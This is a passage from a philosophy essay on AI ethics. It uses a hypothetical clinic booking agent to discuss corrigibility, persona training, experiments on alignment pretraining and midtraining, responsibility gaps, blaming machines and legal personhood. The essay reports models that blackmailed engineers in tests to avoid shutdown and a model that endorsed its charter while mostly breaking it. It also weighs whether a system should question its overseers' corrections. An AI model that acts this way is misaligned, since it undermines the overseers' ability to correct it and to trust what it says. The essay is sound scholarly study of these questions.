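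| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledgement of reasonable disagreement and uncertainty | Staff decide between one urgent patient and five routine ones |
| Systemic resilience | The same standards under attack or strain | A patient can't jump the queue by typing in false instructions |
| Trustworthiness | A record on the other criteria that justifies relying on the system | Staff check fewer bookings only as the record improves |
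| Corrigibility | Effective correction by people | The 7 a.m. appointments stop when staff object to them |
| Partial transparency | A useful account of how the system reached a decision | Each booking lists the facts that affected it |
| Functional autonomy | Complex work within ethical limits, without constant supervision | The system handles a flu outbreak over a weekend |
| Moral imagination | Sound responses to new problems, and criticism of bad norms | The system warns the manager that her target penalises the sickest patients |

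Moral imagination can conflict with corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction. *Black Box Deployed* illustrates moral imagination with Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he has always been taught that this is wrong. A system trained on texts from the slaveholding South should ideally approve of what Huck did. But the people in a position to correct that system would have been slaveholders, and a corrigible system would have accepted their corrections. An engineer today has to decide how far her system may question its instructions, and the more it may question them, the more she depends on its judgment being right.

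Critics might call all this "moral fakery", because the system only imitates morality. *Black Box Deployed* accepts the comparison with an actor who portrays virtue without having any, provided that he reliably does what a virtuous person would do. It adds that responsible use depends on whether a system acts acceptably, and that waiting for real moral understanding would rule out most advanced AI, which people are already using. The fact that people already use AI is a poor reason to think they should. The comparison with an actor is a better argument, but it depends heavily on the system being reliable. This is harder for the clinic's software than for an actor, because he performs scenes that someone wrote for him and the software will meet patients whom nobody planned for.

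The proposal also points out that people often make moral judgments by intuition and find reasons afterwards. A model that produces a good justification after the fact, which *Black Box Deployed* calls "sound confabulation", would be doing something fairly similar. The paper holds that such explanations help people interpret the system and find its faults, even if they don't describe what caused the output. The claim about finding faults seems doubtful. If the system explains an early appointment by the patient's diabetes when the real cause was his postcode, the engineer will look for the problem in the wrong place. An invented explanation can still be useful if the system acts consistently with it in later cases, which the engineer can check by changing the diagnosis and seeing whether the booking changes.

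Véliz calls algorithms moral zombies, after the philosophers' term for an imaginary being that is physically just like a person but feels nothing. She thinks that an algorithm can't become virtuous by getting better at imitating a virtuous person. Without feeling, she argues, it can hold a value only as an item on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight.

Semler's reply that people understand many harms they have never suffered also applies to this argument. But even if Véliz is right, her argument gives the engineer no reason to stop. A perfect moral zombie would, by definition, make the same bookings as a good clerk. Real software is imperfect, and a weighted list may leave out something that anyone who has waited for a biopsy result would think of. The engineer can treat that as a reason to test the list on such patients.

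### What copying moral judgments assumes

Wallach and Allen's approach also seemed to let engineers avoid old disputes about the nature of morality, since they would copy only the results. Critics object that engineers who do this still take sides in those disputes. If they collect moral judgments, find patterns in them and build those patterns into a machine, they assume that general principles can capture what morality requires. They also assume that people's observable judgments show what is right, so that researchers can discover moral facts by survey.

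The critics' leading example is the Moral Machine experiment, which gathered 40 million decisions about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. People generally preferred to spare the young over the old, the fit over the large, and those of higher status over those of lower status. The researchers hoped that such preferences could contribute to socially acceptable principles for machine ethics. This is more cautious than telling carmakers to follow the votes, but it is hard to see how a preference for sparing people of higher status should inform those principles.

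The critics argue against general principles with a case from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. A man hits a woman with his car and then pays for her medical care, which seems admirable until we learn that he hopes to seduce her away from her partner. Each further payment then makes his conduct look worse. We could add an exception for him to the principle that drivers should make amends, but we would need another for the man who only wants to avoid a lawsuit, and probably many more.

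Critics object to having machines learn what is right from what people choose, and they point to how we bring up children. Parents who want a child to be good, and not merely to fit in, show her examples of exceptionally good people. They also expect her to justify what she does, to herself and to others who may disagree. Training a machine only to copy people's verdicts leaves out both the examples and the justification.

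An engineer can treat survey answers as fallible evidence, much as a doctor treats a patient's description of pain. The description helps the doctor find a broken bone, but it isn't what makes the bone broken. Using survey answers this way doesn't commit the engineer to any particular view of moral facts. But she needs some other way to tell which answers are mistaken, and collecting 40 million more won't provide it. Anyone who rejects the preference for high status, for example, is already relying on something besides the survey.

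The objection to general principles is much weaker against language models, because they learn from broad text. A model can respond differently to Dancy's two drivers because its training text includes many descriptions of people who do kind things for bad reasons. That text also contains minority opinions, arguments against established customs and stories of people who changed their minds, which a tally of votes would leave out. A critic could answer that the network's patterns are only very complicated principles. But if every regularity in someone's judgments counts as a principle, an experienced clerk follows principles too, and the objection applies to people as well as machines.

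The objection about preferences also applies when developers decide which outputs to reward. A model trained on broad text can continue a slaveholder's speech as well as an abolitionist's, so developers have to choose between them. If they reward whatever most raters approve of, they are using approval as the measure of what is right, which is what the critics objected to. They can instead write a standard and train the model to meet it, but then they have to defend the standard.

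### Describing a good character

Anthropic took this course with the constitution for Claude published in January 2026, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why such a description might improve a model's behaviour. Like Shanahan and colleagues, they think a language model first learns to produce many characters. They add that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and that its traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

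On this view, developers should ask what sort of character would give the response in each training example, because training on it will make the Assistant more like that character. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code for ordinary programming requests also began to express a wish to harm people, and why they did not when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches him to bully, and praising him for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches him to act.

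Training a model on a description of a behavior can also lead it to behave that way. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when the researchers told it to respond as Pangolin.

The same mechanism can also produce bad behaviour. Much writing about AI concerns machines like HAL 9000 and the Terminator, and a model that has learned that its character is an AI may draw on them. Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues also want the Assistant to have traits that are rare in fictional characters, such as being comfortable with getting switched off. They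 see Claude's constitution partly as an attempt to create a new type of character for later training to bring out, and write that the document "plays a role in constituting Claude".

If they are right, small falsehoods in training could matter more than they seem to. Marks and colleagues consider a model told to keep its setup text secret. They advise against training it to deny knowing the text, because this rewards a character that lies, and prefer an honest refusal. The company that sells the booking agent should then be wary of training it to express remorse just to calm patients, because this might produce a character that says whatever calms people, including about its own bookings.

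Marks and colleagues recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, because a model that represents its character as mistreated may also represent it as resentful and act accordingly. This as-if treatment of a moral patient is unusual because the pretence is meant to influence the machine as well as the people who deal with it.

Nobody knows how much of a system's behaviour the character explains. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tossed a coin to decide between a harmless sum about dice and a plan for poisoning a city's water. The model's task was to continue the user's message, so it wasn't writing the Assistant's part. It wrote the result that led to the dice 88 per cent of the time and the result that led to the poisoning plan 1 per cent of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model from before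 the later training typically split close to evenly between the two. Something like the Assistant's preferences had influenced words that weren't the Assistant's, which makes it hard to draw a simple distinction between a character and a neutral machine that produces it. In the *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, Anthropic is confident that characters are an important part of the explanation, but less sure that they are the whole of it or will remain so as later training gets longer.

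### Experiments with text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether what a model learns about AI systems changes its own behaviour. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), that were trained on different text about AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

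The researchers then gave each model situations in which it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. They classed one action as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the assistant's developers or users would want. In one situation, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

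| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 per cent is the most impressive result, because the documents didn't match those questions. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent is less convincing, because a model choosing at random between the two answers to each question would have scored 50 per cent, and the extra documents had no effect on the textbook questions. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that stories about good AI improve a model's choices than that stories about bad AI make them worse.

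Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to be assistants, in the same way. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary text still made misaligned choices on 34 per cent of the questions with matching documents, compared with 9 per cent for the model with good examples. Oddly, the model with bad examples now did better than the one with ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in later training. They also stress that their models were far less capable than the leading ones and only answered short questions. A model that picks the right answer to a question about power might behave differently if it had access to a clinic's calendar for a week.

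Anthropic's researchers have found similar effects in larger systems. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discussed a specification of how the models should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

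*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from tests in which models blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Training on situations much like the tests brought blackmail close to zero, but improved behaviour less in very different situations. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced misaligned behaviour by more than a factor of three. A company ran these tests on its own models, so it matters whether outsiders can reproduce the results.

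The strongest contrary evidence comes from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI model sends ships on trading runs, and trained a model on 190 million tokens (pieces of text) describing dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Another model, trained on descriptions of profit-seeking dispatchers and then on the same examples, chose profit 92 per cent of the time. Up to this point, the descriptions had worked very well.

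The researchers then repeated the last stage of training with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, changed to favour profit over the charter. The first model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time after this change, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. In a related experiment with a different form of training, a model that had learned the charter often reasoned about it, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the profitable option.

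Descriptions also helped less with rules that the later examples never illustrated. The charter had seven rules, and in another experiment Baines and colleagues gave the model examples of only five. It applied the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model trained on the same examples without the descriptions. That is a real improvement, but the rate would still be unacceptable for a human clerk.

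These results conflict less with those of Tice and colleagues than they may seem to. The later training that Tice and colleagues used was mostly general practice in chat, science and following instructions. Its safety examples dealt mainly with problems such as toxic language and dangerous requests, and hardly touched on the choices in their test. They therefore showed that a good description can survive training about something else, while Baines and colleagues showed that it may not survive even a little training that contradicts it. Baines and colleagues warn that the leading companies' methods may differ from theirs. But the clinic's engineer should take their result seriously, because a target for waiting times contradicts a description of a fair-minded clerk whenever a slow patient asks for an appointment. If she trains the new system further on the clinic's past bookings, a few dozen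 that favoured speed over need might undo the description, while the system goes on talking about fairness.

### When a description changes what it describes

Anthropic uses the description of Claude as honest to train the model, and intends this to make the model more honest. If the description is a pretence, it changes its prop, the model, unlike the game in Walton's example, where children in a wood call a stump a bear without making it any more like one.

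Before training, the sentence "the booking system asks before it cancels" describes a plan, like an architect's drawing of an unbuilt house, and is not a pretence. After training, it is a claim that the engineer can check against the log. If the claim is false, she has more work to do. If it is true, nobody has to pretend anything, because a description of conduct stops being a fiction in Vaihinger's sense once the conduct matches it.

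This is harder to say of "the system is fair", which can mean two things. It may mean only that patients with equal needs wait equally long, which training can make true. It may also mean that the system gives sick patients more time because it understands why their needs count, as Semler's account of moral agency requires. A model trained on descriptions of a fair clerk will tend to produce whatever such a clerk would say, including his explanations and expressions of concern. If it then outputs "I care about these patients", that is very poor evidence that it does, and the more thoroughly the training text describes the character, the less anyone can learn from the model's description of itself.

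Someone who thinks the right functional organisation is enough for moral agency could reply that training might eventually produce it. Children also become honest partly because adults treat them as honest before they are. This is possible, but the engineer would need evidence that the system understood what it was doing. Tice and colleagues found good choices on questions their documents didn't cover, which is a start, but picking the better of two written answers doesn't show that a model knows why it is better.

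She can meet the clinic's request without that evidence, because reliable conduct doesn't depend on moral agency. Paying out the right sum a million times brings a cash machine no closer to being a moral agent, while a clerk who sells early appointments for bribes is one despite his conduct. Suppose the new system books fairly for three years and then, after an update, drops every patient who needs an interpreter. Those three years gave the clinic good reason to rely on the system, but no reason to think that it has betrayed anyone.

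## Blaming a machine that cannot deserve blame

When the receptionist discovers the cancellations, she types into the chat window, "You had no right to do that to those people." If the booking agent is not a moral agent, it doesn't deserve the rebuke. Some philosophers think nobody else deserves one either in cases like this. Others think she may have good reason to rebuke the booking agent anyway.

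### The responsibility gap

People have traditionally held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this stops being fair once machines learn. One of his examples, which Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, retells, is a lift system that learns to shorten people's waits. Its maker may be able to prove that it will perform well in the long run, but can't predict what it will do in a given situation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

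1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict and control it well enough.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for what it does.
4. Nobody can properly hold the machine responsible, because it is not a moral agent.
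5. When such a machine does harm, there may therefore be no one whom it is fair to hold responsible.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns for itself, the less responsible they are for what it does, like the parents of a grown-up child. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk of stray shells, but the aircraft, unlike a shell, chooses its own target. Sparrow also rules out blaming the machine, because nobody can punish it (quoted in Danaher,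 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because he thinks the least we owe our enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for killing them.

The second step is the weak one in the clinic's case. The manager couldn't have predicted which 43 patients would lose their appointments, but she gave the software a target and the power to cancel, and assigned nobody to check its work. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't escape blame by saying he didn't know which child it would bite. Sparrow accepts that programmers are responsible if they were negligent, so the gap he describes exists only when everyone involved has taken reasonable care.

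### The retribution gap

A person who has suffered harm may want compensation, which an insurance fund could pay without anyone being at fault. She may also want retribution, which means that the wrongdoer suffers because he deserves to. An insurance fund can't deserve to suffer, and Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, therefore thinks that a gap in retribution is much harder to close than a gap in compensation. His argument has six steps:

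1. When an agent causes a morally serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment for it.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more of these harms.
3. People will therefore want to punish robots, or the people who made them.
4. But often neither the robots nor the people who made them will deserve it.
5. If people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
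6. The spread of robots will therefore create retribution gaps.

For the first step, he cites experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and research showing that people who say they favour deterrence still tend to punish according to what offenders deserve. For the fourth, he argues that robots lack the mental capacities that guilt requires, and that the developers on a large team may each bear too little blame to match the harm.

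Danaher concedes that a strict retributivist needn't see any gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. The gap is between the punishment people want and what anyone deserves, and he worries that they will punish scapegoats. Kraaijeveld responds in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) by attacking the intuitions behind the desire for retribution. The philosopher Peter Königs replies more practically that penalties aimed at preventing future harm could satisfy the public's wish for justice. The clinic could suspend the software, publish what went wrong and change how it approves new systems. Many patients would probably accept that, although someone whose cancer went undetected for three months might not.

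### Too much responsibility, or a gap that does little harm

Several philosophers think others have given up too early on finding someone responsible. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to decide who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) and says that AI creates an abundance of responsibility.

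Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it harmed. He thinks a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she was not at fault. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to ask the driver what happened. The driver may only be able to say that he did his best and failed, but he would wrong them if he shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him.

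With AI, many people can be answerable for the same harm. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software, which Carol designed, speeds up when its sensors detect clear conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the sensors misread a brief clearing as safe conditions, and the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and that adding more contributors wouldn't excuse either of them.

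On this view, the manager, the developers and whoever approved the software may all owe the clinic's patients an explanation. That would give the patients a good part of what they want, but not necessarily anyone to blame or punish, because people who are answerable in Kiener's sense may be blameless. This fits Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's claim, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, that the responsibility gap is a set of problems rather than a single one.

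Königs accepts that gaps in blameworthiness may occur, but thinks they needn't worry us much. As Champagne presents his view, they can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Careless people are to blame however autonomous their machine is, so companies still have an incentive to be careful. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, Danaher's later work argues that some gaps may even be good.

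Champagne replies that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Responsibility is good and a gap is the lack of it, so anyone who admits that there are gaps has admitted that there is a problem. But Königs had already answered that if gaps are problems by definition, he will deny that there are any. Champagne would count this denial as progress, but it leaves open whether anything bad happens when a machine does harm and nobody is at fault.

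Königs wants engineers to do more to foresee and limit harm. Champagne's better argument is that they can't control a truly autonomous machine, because nobody can foresee what it will do. He compares such a machine to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who go wherever they like. The hero throws it away, and Champagne thinks we might do the same with autonomous AI. But an officer who fired that revolver in a crowded street would be reckless because he couldn't tell where the bullets would go. The example therefore seems to support Königs, at least when the danger is obvious beforehand. A useful machine that had passed every reasonable test is a harder case. Danaher thinks it would be unfair to call its makers reckless simply for building it.

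In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) trace much of this dispute to an older one about what responsibility is. Some philosophers think a person's capacities determine whether she is responsible, so we can be wrong to blame her. Others, following Strawson, think our practices of holding people responsible determine it. Oimann and Tollon found no one who held Strawson's view and also believed in responsibility gaps.

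The practice-based view creates a problem for as-if blame. If enough people blamed booking software for long enough, the software might become responsible, and they would no longer be pretending. Supporters of the view can answer that blame must also be fitting. They need an answer like this anyway, because toddlers wouldn't become morally responsible if most people started treating them as if they were.

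### Altehenger and Menges's case for blame

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, mostly leave aside whether AI systems deserve blame and ask whether blaming them would have a point. They consider only systems that are agents in a minimal sense, which they take from Christian List. Such a system has:

- states that represent how things are, as beliefs do;
- states that motivate it, as desires or goals do;
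- the capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

They assume that many existing systems meet these conditions. Toddlers and many animals meet them too, so minimal agency doesn't show that something deserves blame. They then argue:

1. Our practices of blame have several valuable functions.
2. If blame would still perform enough of these functions to have a point when aimed at a certain kind of thing, we have a pro tanto reason to extend it to that kind of thing.
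3. Blame would still perform enough of them when aimed at AI systems.
4. We therefore have a pro tanto reason to extend blame to AI systems.

A pro tanto reason counts in favour of doing something, but other reasons may outweigh it. Altehenger and Menges don't conclude that anyone ought to blame a machine. They use "blame" broadly, to cover open anger, silent resentment and even calmly unfriending someone online.

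The table applies the main purposes of blame to the receptionist's rebuke. Most of these purposes come from their paper. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) lists deterrence among the purposes it collects from the wider literature.

| Purpose of blame | Does it work on the booking agent? | What must the receptionist believe? |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a judgment | Yes, if anyone reads it | That the cancellations were unacceptable |
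| Protesting for the victims | Yes, if patients or colleagues hear of it | That the patients should have had better treatment |
| Affirming a norm | Yes, for the same audience | That sick patients should not lose their appointments for being slow |
| Changing the wrongdoer | Only if the complaint affects the software's instructions or training | That complaints have some effect |
| Starting a moral conversation | Yes among the staff, doubtfully with the agent | That there is something to discuss |
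| Deterring others | Hardly at all, unless it costs some company money or reputation | That others will notice and mind |
| Managing a relationship | Yes, if staff stop relying on the agent to cancel | That it can't be trusted with this task |
| Giving the guilty what they deserve | No | That the agent is guilty and that blame can harm it |

In every row but the last, she can sincerely hold the necessary belief while only pretending that the agent is guilty. Retribution is different because it requires that someone guilty actually suffer. Altehenger and Menges reject retribution as a goal, and they also doubt that blame could harm a current AI system. To do so, blame would presumably have to cause the system pain, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or lower the quality of its life, and they find it hard to see how a rebuke could do any of these to software.

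Protest is one of their clearest examples of a purpose that blame can still serve when a machine cannot deserve it. They imagine a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed ahead of pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians can protest against this whether or not the car understands them, just as people protest against a dictator who will never hear of it, or condemn American slaveholders who died long ago. The comparison shows that blame doesn't need a listener, but not that it doesn't need a wrongdoer, because dictators and slaveholders deserve blame. If nobody did wrong, the protesters can still say that the pedestrians should have been safer, but they are pretending when they accuse the car of wronging them.

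Blame also tells bystanders what the blamer stands for. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who angrily tells it off shows the other customers that she is on their side, and she may have to do so on the spot, when nobody from the company is there. They add that blame is good evidence of a person's values because it is quick, almost automatic, and so hard to fake. This is a problem for as-if blame, because people can plan a pretence. If the diner had agreed beforehand to pretend to scold the robot, the others would learn much less about her from it. They would learn more if she complained to the owner or left without eating.

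Altehenger and Menges explain how blame helps manage relationships by drawing on T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that blaming someone involves revising one's attitudes to him because he has damaged a relationship. They imagine an employer who finds that his butler draws up staff plans carelessly, and so gives the job to someone else. If software that replaced the butler began to neglect the staff plans and hunt for bargains online, its users could respond in much the same way. Scanlon holds that something can be a party to this kind of relationship if it can make decisions and can meet the relationship's standards regularly and not by accident. Altehenger and Menges think many AI systems can do both. The clinic's staff can certainly stop trusting the agent with cancellations, but it is less clear that this counts as blame, since they would also stop trusting a lock that kept jamming.

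Altehenger and Menges say that blame is fully appropriate only if it is fitting, deserved and permissible, and they leave open whether any AI system will ever meet that standard. Blaming innocent people is unfair largely because it harms them, so if blame can't harm a machine, this objection doesn't apply. Altehenger and Menges admit that blaming the machine could still draw attention away from a guilty designer or company, and that this may outweigh the reason for blaming it.

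This is a good argument that blaming the agent need not be pointless or unfair, but it doesn't show that blame is the best way to achieve any of these purposes. Gogoshin argues that the practice of blame does damage even among people, and that there are better ways to get what we value from it. The receptionist could put a notice on the clinic's door saying that the cancellations were wrong and that the patients deserved better. This would serve most of the purposes of her rebuke and reach far more patients.

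### Blame that makes people responsible

Blaming someone who is not yet fully responsible sometimes helps them become responsible. A father tells his three-year-old that it was mean to push her brother, and asks how she would like it. She only half understands him, but after a few hundred conversations like this she will understand, partly because he spoke to her as if she already did.

Bernard Williams described blame of this kind as proleptic, meaning that it anticipates something that isn't there yet. He was mainly thinking of adults. A man who doesn't care that he has hurt his friend may still want the respect of people he respects. When they blame him as if he had a reason to behave better, that wish can give him one. Victoria McGeer gives blame an even larger part in moral development. As Gogoshin explains, she thinks that recognising and responding to moral reasons is a social skill,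 and that people need feedback from others both to acquire it and to keep it.

Altehenger and Menges describe two ways in which blame could improve a machine. In the simpler one, the system registers that people are blaming it and alerts a human supervisor, who decides whether they are right and adjusts its priorities. Although this retraining looks rather like bringing up a child, it differs in that the supervisor is the one who learns from the blame. A note reporting 43 wrongful cancellations would have been just as useful to her as a rebuke.

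Developers could instead train the system on many rebukes so that it learns from new ones by itself. This is closer to how children learn, but the system may learn only which actions attract rebukes. If patients complain about cancellations, it might start giving slow patients appointments at 7 a.m., when they are less likely to complain. Children also learn to hide what they have done, but most of them eventually care about the brother they pushed. The software has no obvious counterpart to Williams's wish for respect or McGeer's sensitivity to reasons.

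Testing an AI system in cases that nobody has corrected shows whether correction has changed its behavior more generally. In Anthropic's experiments on blackmail, training on documents and stories about good conduct carried over to new situations better than practice on the tests did. This gives some support to the comparison with raising a child, since a parent who explains why pushing is wrong will probably also teach more than one who only says "stop". But a model can use explanations in its training without understanding them as a child does.

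Altehenger and Menges think machines may respond to blame even better than people do, because weakness of will won't stop a system from acting on a lesson it has learned. The model that learned the ship dispatchers' charter is a reason to doubt this, because it could keep endorsing the charter while usually breaking it. We would call that weakness of will in a person, or perhaps hypocrisy.

The biggest difference is that developers have options that parents lack. A father can't directly change how much weight his daughter gives to other people's pain, so he has to talk to her as if she were a little more responsible than she is. The clinic's engineer can change the software's target, add a rule or replace the system. If blaming the software improved it, she could use blame as another training method, but she wouldn't depend on it as parents do.

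### Whether pretended blame is still blame

An actor who denounces Macbeth on stage is not blaming anyone. If the receptionist's rebuke is the same kind of performance, she may not be blaming the agent either, and then the argument for blaming AI systems doesn't directly support what she does. Whether her rebuke counts as blame depends on what blame is, and Altehenger and Menges deliberately stay neutral on that question.

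If blaming someone means judging that he is at fault, then nobody can blame by pretending to, just as nobody can believe something by pretending to believe it. On this view, the receptionist only pretends to blame the agent, though this may still comfort a patient who is watching.

If blame is an emotion, the answer is less simple, because the receptionist's anger may be real even though the clerk she imagines is not, just as people cry real tears at a sad film. But anger at a person normally fades when we learn that he didn't do it or couldn't help it, and the receptionist knows from the start that the agent isn't guilty. She can be angry while imagining the clerk, but her anger gives her no reason to treat the software any differently.

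If Scanlon is right that blame consists in changing a relationship, some of her blame need not involve pretence. She really does stop trusting the agent, and the manager takes away its permission to cancel.

The receptionist can combine all of these. She thinks the cancellations were unacceptable, she is genuinely angry, and she has stopped relying on the agent. Her only pretense is that the agent is guilty, which is the part Fisher would treat as fiction. This is coherent, but she can't demand that the agent suffer for what it did, because she doesn't believe it deserves to.

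Danaher considers whether people could close the retribution gap by treating robots as if they were guilty. His example is Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in the television comedy *Fawlty Towers*, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher objects that we would be "tricking ourselves" into thinking we had found someone who deserved punishment, and that manufacturers might design robots to attract blame that the manufacturers deserved. A person who knows she is pretending hasn't tricked herself, but the pretence probably won't satisfy her for long, because she wanted the guilty party to suffer and knows that nobody has.

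### People who want to punish machines

Some people take their anger out on machines. In 2018, after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, people near Phoenix, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. They may have been angry with the vans, or they may have wanted to hurt the company that owned them.

Experiments can separate these targets. Danaher describes a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous, and blamed it less when it explained what it was doing. An earlier study by Hinds and colleagues found that people held robots less responsible when the robots looked less human. Danaher thinks explanations and appearance should make no difference, because guilt depends on whether the robot had the necessary capacities and used them. He is surely right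 about appearance, but an explanation might reasonably matter if it showed that the robot had followed someone's instructions.

Gabriel Lima and colleagues examined the wish to punish AI in two studies with 3,559 participants in total, reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). People wanted to punish automated agents for causing harm, although they did not think the agents had mental states. They also doubted that punishment would achieve either deterrence or retribution, and they were unwilling to let automated agents own assets or have physical independence, which the researchers treat as preconditions for legal punishment.

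These participants may have been inconsistent, wanting to punish the machine while believing that punishment would do no good. But the results also fit the idea that people punish partly to express condemnation or to side with a victim, which doesn't require the machine to suffer or learn anything. A survey can't easily distinguish these explanations, since someone may choose "punish" because it is the strongest available way to say that a harm matters. Researchers could test this by first letting some participants write a public statement condemning the harm, or watch an engineer correct the system. If far fewer of those participants then wanted to punish the machine, most had probably wanted someone to take the harm seriously.

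## Treating machines as persons or wrongdoers in law

A patient who missed a cancer check because the booking agent cancelled it can sue the clinic or the company that sold the software. She can't sue the software itself, because no court would accept it as a defendant and it has no money to pay her. A legislature could change both facts by passing a law. Its members wouldn't have to believe that the software had done wrong, since judges and legislators have relied on legal fictions for centuries.

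### Fuller on legal fictions

In 1774 an English court considered whether a man named Fabrigas could sue the British governor of Minorca for imprisoning and banishing him. English courts traditionally tried only events that had happened in an English county, so his lawyers stated that Minorca was in London, in the parish of St Mary-le-Bow. The court didn't let the governor dispute it.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller wrote the standard modern account of legal fictions in the early 1930s. In his definition, which *Constitutional Fictions* reproduces, a legal fiction is either a statement that someone makes "with a complete or partial consciousness of its falsity" or a false statement that people recognise as useful. It is therefore neither a lie nor a mistake. Fuller compared fictions to scaffolding, which builders take down when they have finished. The notes to *Legal Fictions and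 Juristic Truth* include his remark that a fiction is "wholly safe" only if people use it in full awareness that it is false. Jeremy Bentham was far more hostile to fictions and thought judges used them to take over the legislature's job.

The fiction about Minorca was also safe because the judges concluded from it only that they could hear the case. The islanders did not have to pay London's parish rates as a result. A legislature that declared the booking agent a person would have to limit the consequences just as strictly. For instance, it might want to let patients sue the agent without making it homicide to switch the agent off.

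### What a company has that a booking agent lacks

People who propose legal personhood for machines usually have companies in mind. A company's founders register it and put in money, which then belongs to the company. Contracts that directors sign on its behalf bind the company, not the directors. If it loses a lawsuit, the winner collects from the company's property. Its shareholders normally lose only what they invested, but this protection is a separate choice from granting legal personhood. The British Parliament let companies become legal persons by registering in 1844 but gave their shareholders limited liability only in 1855.

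Companies are one of several kinds of non-human legal person. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), lists Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, waqfs (Islamic endowments) and rivers. She argues that for two thousand years all of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents are the reverse, because they act in practice but have no legal status, and sometimes nobody can identify a responsible human behind them.

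A company's personhood may no longer be a fiction. If "person" means a human being, calling a company a person is false, but lawyers now use the word for anything that can have legal rights and duties. In that sense a company is a person, and a machine could become one without any pretence. As List (2021) explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, this need not imply anything about the machine's moral importance. A university has the right to own buildings and hire staff because it couldn't teach anyone otherwise, not because it matters for its own sake. List calls rights like these derivative. He thinks legislators should give them to AI systems only if doing so serves humans and other beings that matter for their own sake, and he suspects it would not for systems with limited autonomy.

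The clinic's agent lacks most of what makes a company useful as a legal person, though a law could supply some of it:

| What a company has | Does the booking agent have it? | Could a law supply it? |
|---|---|---|
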